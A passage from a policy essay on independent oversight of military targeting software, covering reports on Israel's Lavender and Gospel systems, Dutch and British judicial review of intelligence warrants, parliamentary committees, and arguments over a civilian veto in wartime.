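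Several of the 18 recommendations concern the Military Advocate General, who advises commanders on what is lawful and later decides whether to prosecute the soldiers who acted on that advice. The commission called this a "dual hat". It proposed changes to how the Advocate General is appointed, to the post's tenure and rank, and to its professional relationship with the attorney general. To address the dual role, it made recommendations on how the chief military prosecutor is appointed.

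Political pressure on the military advocate general continued. Lawfare, an American legal publication, describes more than a decade of attacks by right-wing politicians who accused the army's lawyers of restricting soldiers too much. A fixed term protects the advocate general from a hostile minister, but Yifat Tomer-Yerushalmi, who held the post during most of the Gaza war, resigned in October 2025 over a serious breach of the rules. She had admitted approving the leak of a video that appeared to show soldiers abusing a detainee.

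### The General Staff's fact-finding mechanism

Before 2014, the army's lawyers often relied on the unit's own operational debriefing to decide whether to investigate a death. The Turkel Commission recommended a separate fact-finding assessment, and the General Staff created a mechanism for this during the 2014 Gaza war. Teams of officers from outside the chain of command responsible for the incident collect evidence and pass it to the Military Advocate General, who closes the case, asks for more evidence, or orders a criminal investigation.

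The mechanism is a real improvement on letting a unit report on itself. But its members are serving or reserve officers, and they may have to examine orders given by the chief of the general staff, who heads their organisation. The International Commission of Jurists (2022), a group of judges and lawyers that promotes the rule of law, lists the mechanism among the gaps in how Israel opens investigations, and says that the military justice system falls short on independence, impartiality and promptness.

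Few cases have ended in charges. After the 2014 war the Military Advocate General's office reported receiving complaints about some 360 incidents. By August 2016 prosecutors had charged three soldiers, all in connection with looting. Adalah, a legal centre for Israel's Arab minority, and Al Mezan had filed criminal complaints over 28 incidents and demanded independent investigations. B'Tselem stopped referring complaints to the military justice system in 2016, which removed one of the main ways military lawyers learned of deaths that commanders had not reported.

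The British research group Action on Armed Violence traced 52 cases between the start of the war in October 2023 and June 2025 in which the Israeli army said it was investigating, or would investigate, alleged harm or misconduct. The group relied on press reports, so it will have missed some cases. Those it found include abuse of prisoners as well as air strikes.

| Outcome by June 2025 | Cases |
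|---|---|
| Prison sentence | 1 |
| Other finding of a violation | 5 |
| Closed without a finding of fault | 7 |
| Under review, or no outcome reported | 39 |

The 39 unresolved cases, some well over a year old, are a stronger reason for concern than the low rate of charges. A low rate does not prove bias, because many deaths in war are lawful and evidence is hard to collect in a bombed city.

The mechanism can work quickly when a case matters to Israel's allies. On 1 April 2024 Israeli drones killed seven aid workers from the charity World Central Kitchen. Within days the army had published findings and dismissed two officers. The mechanism's head, Yoav Har-Even, was a retired major general and the chief executive of Rafael, a state-owned arms company, so he had two of the ties that make a reviewer affiliated. One of the dead was Australian, and Australia sent Mark Binskin, a retired air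 chief marshal, to examine the army's response. He broadly accepted its account. Israel gave a foreign officer access to a wartime inquiry within weeks of the strike, which weakens the claim that secrecy makes outside review impossible.

### Lavender and Gospel

Most of what is publicly known about Israel's targeting software comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham's articles in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner, *Local Call*. The army has acknowledged Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites to strike. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, said in 2023 that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new system produced 100 a day during the May 2021 war.

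In April 2024 Abraham reported, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to be militants and marked up to 37,000 of them in the first weeks of the war. The officers said the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found that about 90% were right, and then approved the list for wide use. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that it belonged to a man. The officers also said that the army allowed a strike on a junior militant even if it was expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians, and that it often bombed the men at home at night.

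The army disputes most of this. It says it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence sources. It also says that analysts must examine each target independently and that commanders assess proportionality for each strike. It denies having had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. *The New York Times* later reported from military records and interviews that an order of 7 October 2023 let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. This supports part of Abraham's account. The army told the newspaper that its methods had remained lawful.

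The two accounts of Lavender could partly describe the same thing. A database that combines sources and uses them to rank people is a decision-support system, even if the military does not call it AI. How analysts used the ranking matters more, and only logs of their work could establish that.

If the reported figures are correct, 10% of 37,000 is about 3,700 people wrongly marked. Some of them may have had loose links to Hamas, and not everyone marked was attacked. But the Supreme Court had required convincing information and careful verification in cases of doubt, and it is hard to see how a 20-second check could provide either. Lack of time is a poor excuse, since 50 analysts could spend ten minutes on each of the 37,000 names in about 15 eight-hour shifts. That is slow for a commander who wants to act quickly, but it is a short delay in a war that lasted years.

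In 2011 a commission made up mostly of former security officials judged 13 civilian deaths disproportionate when the target was the head of Hamas's military wing. Twelve years later, officers reportedly had advance permission to cause at least as many civilian deaths to kill a junior member. This casts doubt on the commission's confidence that the security services had learned the lessons of the 2002 strike. It does not prove that any given later strike was unlawful, because the commission was judging the outcome of one strike with hindsight, and the war that followed the attack of 7 October was on a far larger scale.

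No body with independent members is publicly known to have reviewed Gospel or Lavender, measured their error rates or approved the thresholds. Military lawyers may have done so in secret. Israel has not joined Additional Protocol I, so it is not bound by the treaty's duty to review new means of warfare. The fact-finding mechanism examines individual incidents, so it is badly suited to finding errors in a model. A family whose house the army has bombed cannot know that software gave the man next door a high score, so it has no reason to complain about the software. Finding a 10% error rate requires a random sample of the system's output, including names that led to no strike and no complaint.

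The cut-off score would also need review. The officers told Abraham that lowering it made many more people count as militants. Lowering the score can therefore add thousands of people to a target list without any change to the code.

### Waiting for victory

A state commission of inquiry could examine such questions without ministers choosing its members. The Israel Democracy Institute's *State Commissions of Inquiry* explains that the government decides whether to hold one and defines its subject, but the president of the Supreme Court appoints the members, and a serving or retired judge must lead it. Polls show wide support in Israel for a state commission on the failure to prevent the attack of 7 October 2023. Targeting is a different subject, but the dispute over this commission shows that the government controls whether an independent review begins in wartime.

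Netanyahu resisted a commission while the country was at war, according to Dawn's *Israeli top court hears pleas for state inquiry on Hamas raid*. Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 72,500 dead in the Israeli campaign by the time the Supreme Court held a hearing on whether to require one. A government lawyer shocked the judges by telling them that any commission should wait until "victory on all fronts", and that the decision belonged to elected officials even where they had clear conflicts of interest (Israel National News, *Justice Sohlberg*). The attorney general's representative argued that a commission was urgently needed. The government's position would let the people whose decisions a commission would examine delay it for as long as they kept the war going.

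Israel has held such an inquiry during a war before. In September 1982, the government ordered a state commission on the massacre of Palestinians by an allied Lebanese militia in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut. Yitzhak Kahan, then president of the Supreme Court, chaired it, joined by another Supreme Court judge and a retired major general. They reported in February 1983, less than five months later, and recommended that Ariel Sharon give up the defence ministry, which he did. The panel had one military insider, while the Shehadeh commission had three and later two, and it made findings against the defence minister and senior generals while Israeli troops were still in Lebanon.

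## Judges and parliamentary committees that oversee secret operations

The Kahan commission worked quickly, but it started only after the massacre. In the Netherlands and Britain, independent reviewers, most of them judges, rule on many intelligence operations, such as phone taps, hacking and similar surveillance, before they begin, and can refuse them. Neither country is fighting a large war of its own, but the requests are secret and sometimes urgent, so these reviews are a fair test of whether secrecy and speed rule out a binding veto.

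### The Dutch board

The Netherlands has a civilian intelligence service, the AIVD, and a military one, the MIVD. The AIVD needs permission from the interior minister, and the MIVD from the defence minister, before hacking a computer or using many other intrusive powers. A board called the Toetsingscommissie Inzet Bevoegdheden (TIB) then reviews the permission. If the board finds it unlawful, the service may not use the power.

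The board has three members, two with broad experience in the judiciary and one with technical expertise, according to TIB's report on 2025. Three substitutes give it some protection against the empty seats that disabled the American privacy board. Its budget of €2.15 million comes from the prime minister's ministry, not from the two ministries whose decisions it reviews.

Members ask whether the power is necessary, whether the intrusion is proportionate to the aim, whether a less intrusive method would work, whether the service has targeted the power as narrowly as possible, and whether the request meets the law's formal requirements. They judge only lawfulness, so they can't refuse an operation just because they think it unwise. In a July 2017 debate, Dutch senators asked how this arrangement fitted with ministers' responsibility to parliament. The government answered that ministers always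 remain responsible for the system as a whole (Eerste Kamer, 2017).

Permission usually lasts three months, and the board must review each renewal. It therefore reviews a years-long operation about four times a year.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests reviewed | 4,445 | 4,615 |
| Refusals | 159 (3.6%) | 206 (4.5%) |
| Share of requests using the urgency procedure | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| Urgency wrongly claimed | 14 | 4 |

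The number of requests had already risen by more than 30% in 2024, according to *Toename inzet bijzondere bevoegdheden door inlichtingendiensten* in the trade magazine Security Management.

The board classed more than a quarter of its 2025 refusals of AIVD requests, and about 15% of its refusals of MIVD requests, as avoidable, usually because the request left something out. It partly blamed the AIVD's decision to do less internal legal checking. The board later approved nearly 70% of the refused requests in revised form, often with a narrower aim.

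About 60 refusals stood, roughly one a week. Some concerned "non-targets", people or companies that pose no threat but may hold information about someone who does. The board accepts spying on non-targets in some circumstances, but on a much smaller scale than the services want.

### The complaint about delay

The services complained that prior review slowed their pursuit of foreign hackers. Since July 2024 a temporary law has loosened the rules for investigating countries with offensive cyber programmes. In *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet* (2025), a letter to parliament, the interior and defence ministers described the law as a way to give the services speed and agility.

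The law removed the board's prior review for some powers and in some cases replaced it with binding supervision by a second watchdog, the CTIVD, which checks operations during and after they run. It also relaxed one of the board's tests, so the services no longer have to justify each customer channel separately when they explore internet cables to find useful traffic. But it extended the board's review to the real-time collection of traffic and location data because of rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, according to the version of the letter printed by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house.

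The board's figures are good evidence against the general complaint about delay. In its report on 2024, the board said it aimed to deal with every request within a week (TIB, 2025). In 2025 it met this target about 96% of the time, while handling nearly 100 requests a week with a staff of 17, some of them part-time.

It was slower in some operations under the temporary law and attributes the delay to that law. Ministers can now appeal against its decisions in these cases to the Council of State, the highest administrative court, so its refusals have to cover every legal point in full and take longer to write.

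The only appeal so far shows why ministers wanted the right to appeal. In May 2025 the court overturned a refusal and told the board to decide again, because the board had misunderstood how widely the defence minister's permission applied and how the service would reduce the data. If the service had been unable to appeal the board's veto, its main remedy would have been to submit the request again.

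The board also acted to keep one operation running. It expected to have to refuse a renewal under the temporary law, and a refusal might have halted the years-old operation while the minister appealed. It suggested that the service also apply under the ordinary law, and approved that request at once. This was sensible, since the operation qualified under the ordinary law, but it also shows how a reviewer can drift into helping the services get their requests through. Because the operation is secret, an outsider can't easily tell a sensible suggestion from that kind of drift.

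So far the services have used the temporary law for only 70 requests in 2025, or 1.5% of the total. The board thinks it is too early to judge the law's effects.

### Britain's double lock

Britain requires a minister and a judge to agree to the most intrusive intelligence warrants. The UK government's *Report on the Operation of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* calls this a "double lock", under which the minister cannot normally issue the warrant until an independent Judicial Commissioner has approved it. For some police warrants, a chief officer takes the minister's place.

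Under the 2016 act, a commissioner must hold or have held high judicial office. The prime minister can remove a commissioner before the end of a term only if both houses of Parliament agree, except in a few cases such as a prison sentence or bankruptcy. The American privacy board's law gave its members no such explicit protection.

Commissioners review the minister's conclusions on whether a warrant is necessary and proportionate, using the same principles as courts reviewing government decisions. A commissioner who refuses to approve a warrant must give written reasons. The minister can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the system, to decide. If that commissioner also refuses, the minister cannot issue the warrant, but the service can submit a better application.

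Judges rarely refuse applications. According to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), they refused 13 in 2024. Nine of these were among the 6,095 applications for the two most common kinds of warrant, for intercepting communications and for hacking devices. That is a refusal rate of about 0.15% for these warrants, compared with the Dutch board's 4.5%.

The gap between the British and Dutch refusal rates is smaller than it looks, because the two countries count refusals differently. British commissioners asked for clarification in 93 cases, and most of those applicants supplied enough information or revised the application until it passed. The Dutch board counts a refusal even if the service fixes the request a week later. Counting only refusals that stood, the Dutch rate was 1.3%, still almost nine times the British rate. The Dutch board also asks questions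 before it decides, and the British figures include police work, so the difference doesn't prove that British judges are more lenient. A low refusal rate could mean that officials send only strong applications to a strict judge, or that the judge approves nearly everything. Outsiders can judge the Dutch board better from its breakdown of refusals than from the total.

The double lock also does not cover some foreign operations. In 2024 ministers issued 92 warrants for acts abroad by the foreign intelligence service, MI6, and the signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, under a 1994 law that does not require a judge's approval. Intelligence work abroad is closer to military operations than a phone tap in London is, so the British system offers less evidence about military oversight than about oversight of domestic surveillance.

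### One urgent request, hour by hour

Suppose that at 8 pm on a Friday, analysts learn that foreign hackers plan to use a rented server to attack the power grid the next morning. The analysts want to break into the server first. In the Dutch version, the server is in Rotterdam and the MIVD wants access; in the British version, it is in Manchester and GCHQ wants access.

| Time | Netherlands | Britain |
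|---|---|---|
| Friday, 8 pm | The MIVD learns of the plan | GCHQ learns of the plan |
| 9 pm | The service asks the defence minister by phone | GCHQ asks the foreign secretary for an urgent warrant |
| 9:30 pm | The minister agrees orally | The minister agrees, and a senior official can sign if the minister is unable to |
| 9:45 pm | The hack begins without the board's approval | The hack begins without a judge's approval |
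| Overnight | Staff write up the request | Officials notify a Judicial Commissioner |
| Saturday onwards | The request must reach the minister and then the board without delay | The commissioner can rule at any point |
| Wednesday, midnight | No fixed deadline | The commissioner must have ruled by now |

In urgent cases, both countries let the service act before review. British law gives the judge until the end of the third working day after the day the minister issued the warrant to decide, which is about five days in this example because of the weekend. An urgent warrant also expires after the fifth working day unless the minister renews it, which normally requires a judge's approval. Dutch law requires speed but doesn't set a number of hours. In July 2024 the two Dutch watchdogs sent a joint letter asking for urgent requests to be submitted faster, and the board says that most now arrive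 as soon as possible.

If reviewers reject a hacking operation that has already begun, the Dutch service must stop and immediately destroy everything it collected. In Britain, the warrant lapses and GCHQ must stop as soon as it reasonably can. The commissioner may order the material destroyed or restrict its use, but the refusal doesn't make the earlier hacking unlawful.

The Dutch board also checks whether the case was really urgent. If more than seven days passed between the moment the service knew it needed the power and the moment it had to use it, the board generally rejects the claim of urgency. This rule is good because it stops a service from creating an emergency by waiting. But the penalty is weak. In all four cases of wrongly claimed urgency in 2025, the board recorded the breach and imposed no consequences.

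Urgent warrants are much more common in Britain. In 2024 they made up 829 of the 6,086 interception and hacking warrants, or about one in seven. For interception alone, the share was 8.6%, compared with about 2.5% before the double lock existed (Interception of Communications Commissioner, 2016). The Commissioner's examples of urgent cases included a threat to life within 24 hours. Having to wait for a judge may have led agencies to make more urgent requests, but police and intelligence work has also changed since then, and the two sets of figures may define urgency differently.

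### Judges who depend on the services

Even a judge who can veto an operation sees mainly what the service chooses to show. The Dutch board refused one military hacking request in 2025 because the MIVD had left out technical risks. The board caught the omission because it happened to know about those risks already. A board that includes an engineer and reviews the same service's requests every week is more likely to notice such gaps than a panel that meets twice a year.

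In 2023 the British foreign secretary refused to let the Investigatory Powers Commissioner see certain documents, the first time any public authority had done so. The commissioner's office (IPCO) reports that he challenged the decision and obtained them in September 2024. A separate inquiry examined what an officer of MI5, the domestic security service, had told a BBC journalist about an agent. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation*, people in MI5 did not correct a false account, which then appeared in three sets of legal proceedings. For targeting software, automatic logs that staff cannot edit would be more reliable evidence than a service's own description.

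### Committees that may not see live operations

Parliamentary committees seem a natural alternative to judges, since voters elect their members and many committees already receive secrets. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, October 2026) compares six of these committees, focusing on autonomous cyber weapons, which attack computer systems.

Malik and colleagues scored six oversight bodies on five points: a legal right to classified material, the power to compel evidence, closed meetings, the ability to publish findings, and a mandate covering AI or cyber operations. Five of the six did well on access and closed meetings, which the researchers at first found encouraging. But they then concluded that at most one body could receive a report on a particular operation that was under way or about to start.

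| Body | Legal access to secrets | Particular live operations |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: Intelligence and Security Committee | Yes | Generally excluded |
| United States: congressional intelligence committees | Yes | Included for covert action, but not for most military cyber operations |
| Australia: joint intelligence committee | Yes | Excluded outright |
| France: parliamentary intelligence delegation | Yes | Excluded, along with the government's instructions about them |
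| Germany: parliamentary control panel | Government must inform it but can decline | No authority over the armed forces' cyber units |
| India: defence committee | No | Excluded |

In several countries, the law that gives overseers access to secret files also bars them from seeing files on current operations. Malik and colleagues see this as a bargain in which governments agreed to share secrets because legislators promised not to second-guess operations in progress.

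The British entry needs a qualification, because the Justice and Security Act 2013 also lets the committee consider operational matters that the prime minister refers to it, or information that the agencies volunteer. The government could therefore tell the committee about a live operation, but the committee can't require it to. In December 2025 the committee said that its governance, resources and remit had been inadequate for a long time (ISC, 2025).

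Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify a parliamentary oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising an offensive autonomous cyber system that could affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would state who authorised the system, confirm that someone had assessed proportionality, and describe the targets and foreseeable side effects. Members could then question in private the officials responsible for the assessment, because a false story is harder to maintain under questioning than on paper. The committee would publish a summary with the secrets removed.

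The proposal adapts a Canadian rule to get round the ban on reviewing ongoing operations. A Canadian minister can block a parliamentary review of an ongoing operation if the review would be harmful, but must give reasons, and the block ends when the operation does. Under the proposal, the committee would receive the record immediately, and the minister could postpone only the committee's detailed review of it.

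The 72-hour deadline has a stricter precedent in American law, which requires the defense secretary to notify Congress within 48 hours of certain lethal or capture operations against named individuals. By contrast, the defense committees hear about military cyber operations in quarterly briefings, where they can easily overlook a single decision.

The comparison has weaknesses. Malik and colleagues did the scoring themselves from the statutes, which don't show how the committees behave in practice. They checked their scores against three runs of a language model. The runs mostly agreed with each other, but they matched the original scores exactly in only 53% of cases, and they disagreed badly about which bodies can compel evidence. All three runs did support the main finding, that only the American committees are clearly able to receive such a notice. Malik and colleagues also concede that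 their idea about questioning officials is untested.

The larger problem for decision-support AI is that the proposal covers only systems that attack without a human approving each engagement, so Maven and Lavender would fall outside it as long as an officer approves every target. A version for targeting software would need to notify the committee of other events, such as the approval of a new system, a major update or a change in how long analysts must spend on each target. The committee would still only receive notice and could not stop anything.

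### A software version is more like a warrant

An obvious objection to borrowing from surveillance oversight is that a strike, unlike a warrant, can't be cancelled afterwards. If the service starts an urgent hack on Friday and the Dutch board rejects it on Monday, the service can delete the data, although it can't make analysts forget what they read. For single strikes, using the urgent route would mean that the board reviewed each strike after people had died.

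Approving a version of targeting software is much closer to approving a warrant. The approval permits a type of activity for a period, under conditions, and a board can withdraw it. The workload is also manageable. If an army had 20 targeting systems and updated each one significantly every month, a board would face 240 approvals a year, fewer than the Dutch board handles in three weeks. Testing software takes much longer than reading a request, but even if each approval took ten times as much work, the total would be about half the Dutch board's yearly load.

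Renewal requirements would also work well for a board overseeing targeting software. A Dutch intelligence service that wants to keep using a power must describe the results so far. The Dutch board has used this requirement to press the services on cable interception, where it finds the amount of data disproportionate to the useful information gained so far. A targeting board could ask at each renewal how many of the software's suggestions analysts had rejected and how many strikes had hit the wrong building.

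The urgent route would need tighter limits for decision-support AI than it has for surveillance. At the pace reported for the first day of the Iran war, a faulty version that ran for five days before a judge ruled could help select about 5,000 targets. A board could reduce this danger by limiting an unreviewed version to a few units or to defensive use. The Dutch seven-day rule would also help, because a ministry that had planned an update for months could not call it urgent on the day of release.

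Neither the Dutch board nor the British commissioners currently approve the software itself. IPCO has defined which AI tools fall within its oversight, including AI features in ordinary commercial products, and its inspectors now look for them. But the inspectors examine how public authorities use these tools in surveillance, and the judges still approve only warrants.

A Dutch bill that went out for public consultation in August 2026 goes further. The *Wet bescherming nationale veiligheid door de inlichtingen- en veiligheidsdiensten* would create a category of "risk applications", meaning software whose results users cannot know in advance. The category would include any tool designed to select people or organisations for investigation. Before using such software, a service would have to test its reliability, write instructions for users and get the minister's written approval. It would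 also have to keep records of how the software was used and seek a new assessment if circumstances called for it.

In an emergency the minister could allow a service to skip the testing, but the service could not then ask to use intrusive powers against a person solely because of what the software had found. The same rule would suit targeting, where the output of software that has not been through this testing should never be the only evidence for a strike.

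The bill has two weaknesses that anyone copying it should fix. It exempts most software in common public use, so a general-purpose chatbot might escape review because its makers didn't design it to pick out suspects. Its articles on software also require approval from the minister rather than the independent reviewers, and the minister could delegate that approval to the head of the service that wants the software.

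The bill would also merge the board and the CTIVD into one watchdog, as both had asked. At a committee debate recorded in Tweede Kamer's *IVD-aangelegenheden* (2026), the opening speaker, Kathmann, feared that the new safeguards would shrink oversight. She accepted that the services may need to set aside normal rules in a national emergency, but thought the draft bill did not yet confine that power carefully enough. The board planned to study during 2026 whether it could adapt its review process if the international situation required it.

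## Arguments for and against a civilian veto in wartime

The Dutch and British reviewers can stop secret operations, but neither has had to do so while its own country was fighting a major war. Opponents of a similar veto over targeting software argue that wartime is different. They say that command must be undivided, that elected leaders already control the armed forces, that delay can get people killed, that outsiders lack expertise, and that secrecy leaves few people able to serve on a board. These are all strong objections to a board that approves strikes, but some are much weaker when the board approves systems instead.

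### Command must be undivided

The American armed forces made this argument in 1948, while trying to take custody of nuclear weapons from a civilian agency. The *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), reproduces their memorandum, which General Kenneth Nichols was assigned to draft. The memorandum says that authority should run "straight and clean" from the president to the units that fight. If two bodies control one function, each may misunderstand who is responsible for an essential task, and it may go undone even if nobody is negligent. The memorandum applies the same principle to equipment, because planners need to know where the weapons are and what condition they are in, and soldiers need the confidence that comes from handling them.

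Divided responsibility is a convincing argument against a civilian veto over strikes. If a panel rejects an attack on a rocket launcher and the rockets then kill 20 people, the commander can blame the panel and the panel can blame the intelligence it received, so nobody is fully accountable for the deaths.

A veto over AI systems leaves the commander to decide whom to attack, when and with what. Commanders already fight with equipment that other people chose, and engineers can ground a faulty aircraft without taking command of the air force. A veto can still interfere with command when a board withdraws software that a headquarters has built its plans on. In that case, the defence minister should give the order to switch it off through the normal chain of command, so that units still take instructions from one source.

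Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the founding work on civil-military relations, raises a political objection. Huntington points out that civilians are never a single group, so trying to maximise civilian power strengthens some civilians against others. He calls this "subjective" control and prefers "objective" control, in which officers get autonomy in professional matters and stay out of politics in return. He also thought that dividing authority over the armed forces between the president and Congress drew American officers into political fights.

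A veto board would create another venue for disputes. An officer who dislikes the minister's software could lobby the board, and a supplier could lobby both the board and the minister. The best way to limit this drawback is to give the board a narrow job, such as deciding whether a system meets published standards of accuracy and supervision. Huntington's case for professional autonomy is weaker for software than for tactics, since officers have no special insight into a model's errors.

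### Elected leaders already provide civilian control

Board members usually don't answer to voters, so a board that blocks a system the defence minister has approved seems to weaken democratic control of the armed forces.

Eliot Cohen's *Supreme Command* (2002) examines how Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion ran their wars. Cohen rejects the idea that leaders should set the aims and leave the rest to the generals. The four leaders questioned officers closely about details. Cohen calls this an "unequal dialogue" because both sides speak frankly but the civilian has the final say. These cases undercut the claim that civilian questioning must damage a war effort, but the final say belonged to a leader responsible for the whole war, not to a committee.

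Wartime leaders still need someone to check whether military reports are accurate. In 1941 Churchill's scientific adviser had a civil servant, David Butt, compare photographs from night bombing raids with the crews' reports. He found that only about one in three of the aircraft recorded as attacking their targets had come within five miles of them. Butt could not stop a raid, but he showed that a civilian could audit targeting during a war and find a large error.

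Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) explains why a government might need such audits. Feaver treats the government as a principal and the armed forces as the agent it hires to do work it can't do itself. The armed forces know more than the government about what they are doing, and may want different things. Officers "work" when they do what the civilians want and "shirk" when they follow their own preferences. Even an officer who puts in 18-hour days can shirk by exaggerating the drawbacks of an option or by dragging out an unwelcome order.

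In Feaver's model, the government first decides how closely to monitor the armed forces. Close monitoring detects more shirking but requires money and effort. The officers then decide whether to work or shirk, depending on how much their wishes differ from the government's and how likely they are to be punished. If the government detects shirking, it decides whether to punish the officers.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this might apply to targeting. Suppose a minister orders analysts to spend ten minutes on each target nomination, and a headquarters would gain 10 units by skipping the check. The chance of detection is 10%, the minister punishes half of detected cases, and the headquarters loses 100 units when punished. The expected loss from skipping is 0.1 × 0.5 × 100, or 5 units, which is less than the gain, so the headquarters skips the check. If a board reads the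 software's logs and raises the chance of detection to 60%, the expected loss rises to 30 units, and the headquarters obeys.

The board in this example helps the minister without a veto. But if the minister also wants speed and never punishes anyone, the expected penalty is zero however good the board's detection is. A veto would then make a difference, because the board could itself suspend the system.

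However, officers who skip checks with the minister's approval aren't shirking in Feaver's sense, because they are doing what their principal wants. Feaver argues that elected civilians have a right to be wrong, and a board that overrules them limits that right.

This argument still applies to a veto over systems, but it is a better reason to let elected leaders override the board than to deny the board a veto. The head of government could overrule a refusal in writing, for a limited time, and notify the legislature. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board, by contrast, can waive requirements without having to tell Congress. An override would leave the final decision with someone voters can remove, and that person would find it hard to claim later not to have known about the problem.

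### Delay costs lives

This argument is often decisive for a single strike. An urgency procedure like the Dutch or British one wouldn't help, because the review would come after the attack.

Whether reviewing a system is worth the delay depends on how quickly users would otherwise notice a fault. Suppose an update to targeting software would save two lives a day if it works and cause ten deaths a day if it is faulty. Delaying a working update for a seven-day review means 14 lives are not saved. If users would have taken 30 days to notice the fault, blocking a faulty update saves 300 lives. If every life counts equally and the review always catches faults, reviewing updates saves lives on balance when more than about one in 22 is faulty.

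If users would have found the fault within two days, blocking the update saves only 20 lives, so the review is worth the wait only if more than about two in five updates are bad.

A review board should move quickly on software whose failures are obvious, such as a program that tracks incoming drones. It has more reason to take its time over software that nominates buildings as targets in places its users will never visit. The risk of delay is still an argument against a slow board, but it doesn't show that a board shouldn't have a veto.

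### Outsiders lack expertise

Officers know things about war that professors don't. They may also be better at using AI, according to an experiment at West Point, the US Army's academy, that compared cadets with young members of the public (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, led the 2023 revision of the autonomous weapons directive, and Samotin works at West Point.

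In May 2025, 236 of the 529 cadets invited from a compulsory course completed the experiment. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries who had done the same exercise in 2022. All were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, judging by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After most answers, they received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their minds. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing. Each person did five practice rounds, then ten real ones.

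The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves, and from cases where the AI contradicted their first answer.

| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all such cases | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
| Rejected correct AI advice, share of all such cases | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) | 44.4% (229 of 516) |
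| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The estimates in the last row adjust for age, sex, AI background, trust in AI and practice scores. Their 95% confidence intervals are 15.0% to 21.3% for the public and 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets. By these estimates, the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to be misled by bad advice. They were no better at accepting good advice, and in both groups rejecting good advice was a much more common mistake than being misled by bad advice.

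Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores didn't remove the gap, but five pictures are a crude test of skill. The cadets also had three more years to get used to AI, and none of them was choosing real targets.

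The experiment gives some support to the claim that untrained civilians would trust targeting software too much. It provides little evidence about a review board, whose members would spend weeks on test results and could include statisticians or specialists in how people use machines. A government choosing independent members should look for people with that kind of knowledge and then teach them how targeting works.

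Officers would still be useful on the board or as its advisers. The cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits and more worried about its dangers. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while more of the public agreed than disagreed. But filling the board with officers wouldn't necessarily stop it from rejecting good software, since the cadets were just as likely as the public to reject good advice.

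A board could also adapt the experiment as a test by having the ministry insert known false nominations into a training version of the software and count how many the ministry's analysts approve. Board members could understand the result without being good at identifying rocket warehouses themselves.

The objection that civilians lack expertise holds for a veto over individual strikes, because those decisions depend on local knowledge and leave no time to teach board members. If the veto covers whole systems instead, the objection is a reason to choose and train members carefully rather than to reject the veto.

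### Secrecy limits who can serve

In the late 1940s, secrecy kept American officers away from nuclear weapons. Wellerstein (2012) explains in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* that even the bomb casings were classified. Seeing one required a clearance with a full FBI investigation, so the armed forces couldn't practise with them. But the government didn't treat this as a permanent reason to keep officers out, and by 1950 the armed forces had about 1,500 people trained to look after atomic weapons.

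Secrecy is a strong objection to a board that approves strikes. Reviewing 1,000 targets a day would require 63 panels, or 189 members even with only three on each, and all of them would see live intelligence. A board that approves systems needs far fewer people, perhaps nine members, some substitutes and a small staff, and a government can clear all of them in advance.

Secrecy also prevents the public from checking whether a board is doing its job. That could be a reason to give the board less power, but secrecy also weakens boards that can only advise. An advisory board can usually embarrass officials publicly if they ignore its advice. If secrecy prevents that, the board has little influence without a veto.

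### The case for a veto

A ministry has strong incentives to conclude that a system works if it has already bought it, praised it to parliament and trained its staff on it. Officials who discover a fault may have to report it to the people who chose the software. Self-review can fix minor problems quickly, and a review board would depend on it for most of its evidence, but it is a poor way to decide whether to stop using a system. When Israel's Security Agency examined more than 700 complaints about its own interrogations, none led to a criminal investigation.

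Automation bias is the reason to check the software before anyone relies on it. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that people have underestimated the risks of decision-support systems because they assume a human will correct any errors. Dorsey is especially concerned about proportionality, which requires commanders to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage in context. Casualty estimates and numerical cut-offs can reduce that judgment to arithmetic.

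The West Point results weaken this argument somewhat, since they suggest that trained users resist most bad advice. But even a low error rate can kill many people at a large enough scale. If software made 100 false nominations a day, analysts who performed like the cadets would approve about eight. Identifying aircraft is far simpler than judging who is in a building, so the real figure could be much higher or lower.

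A board's approval might also make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate. The cadets were also more willing to change their answers when they believed the source of the advice had been extensively tested. An analyst who knows that an independent board has approved the software may check it less carefully. Each approval should therefore state the error rate and the conditions in which testers measured it, and the false-nomination test should continue afterwards.

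Another argument for a veto is that elections give ministers only a weak reason to protect civilians in enemy territory. A family living next to a suspected rocket warehouse there can't vote against the minister who approved the software, and voters at home may reasonably care more about their own soldiers.

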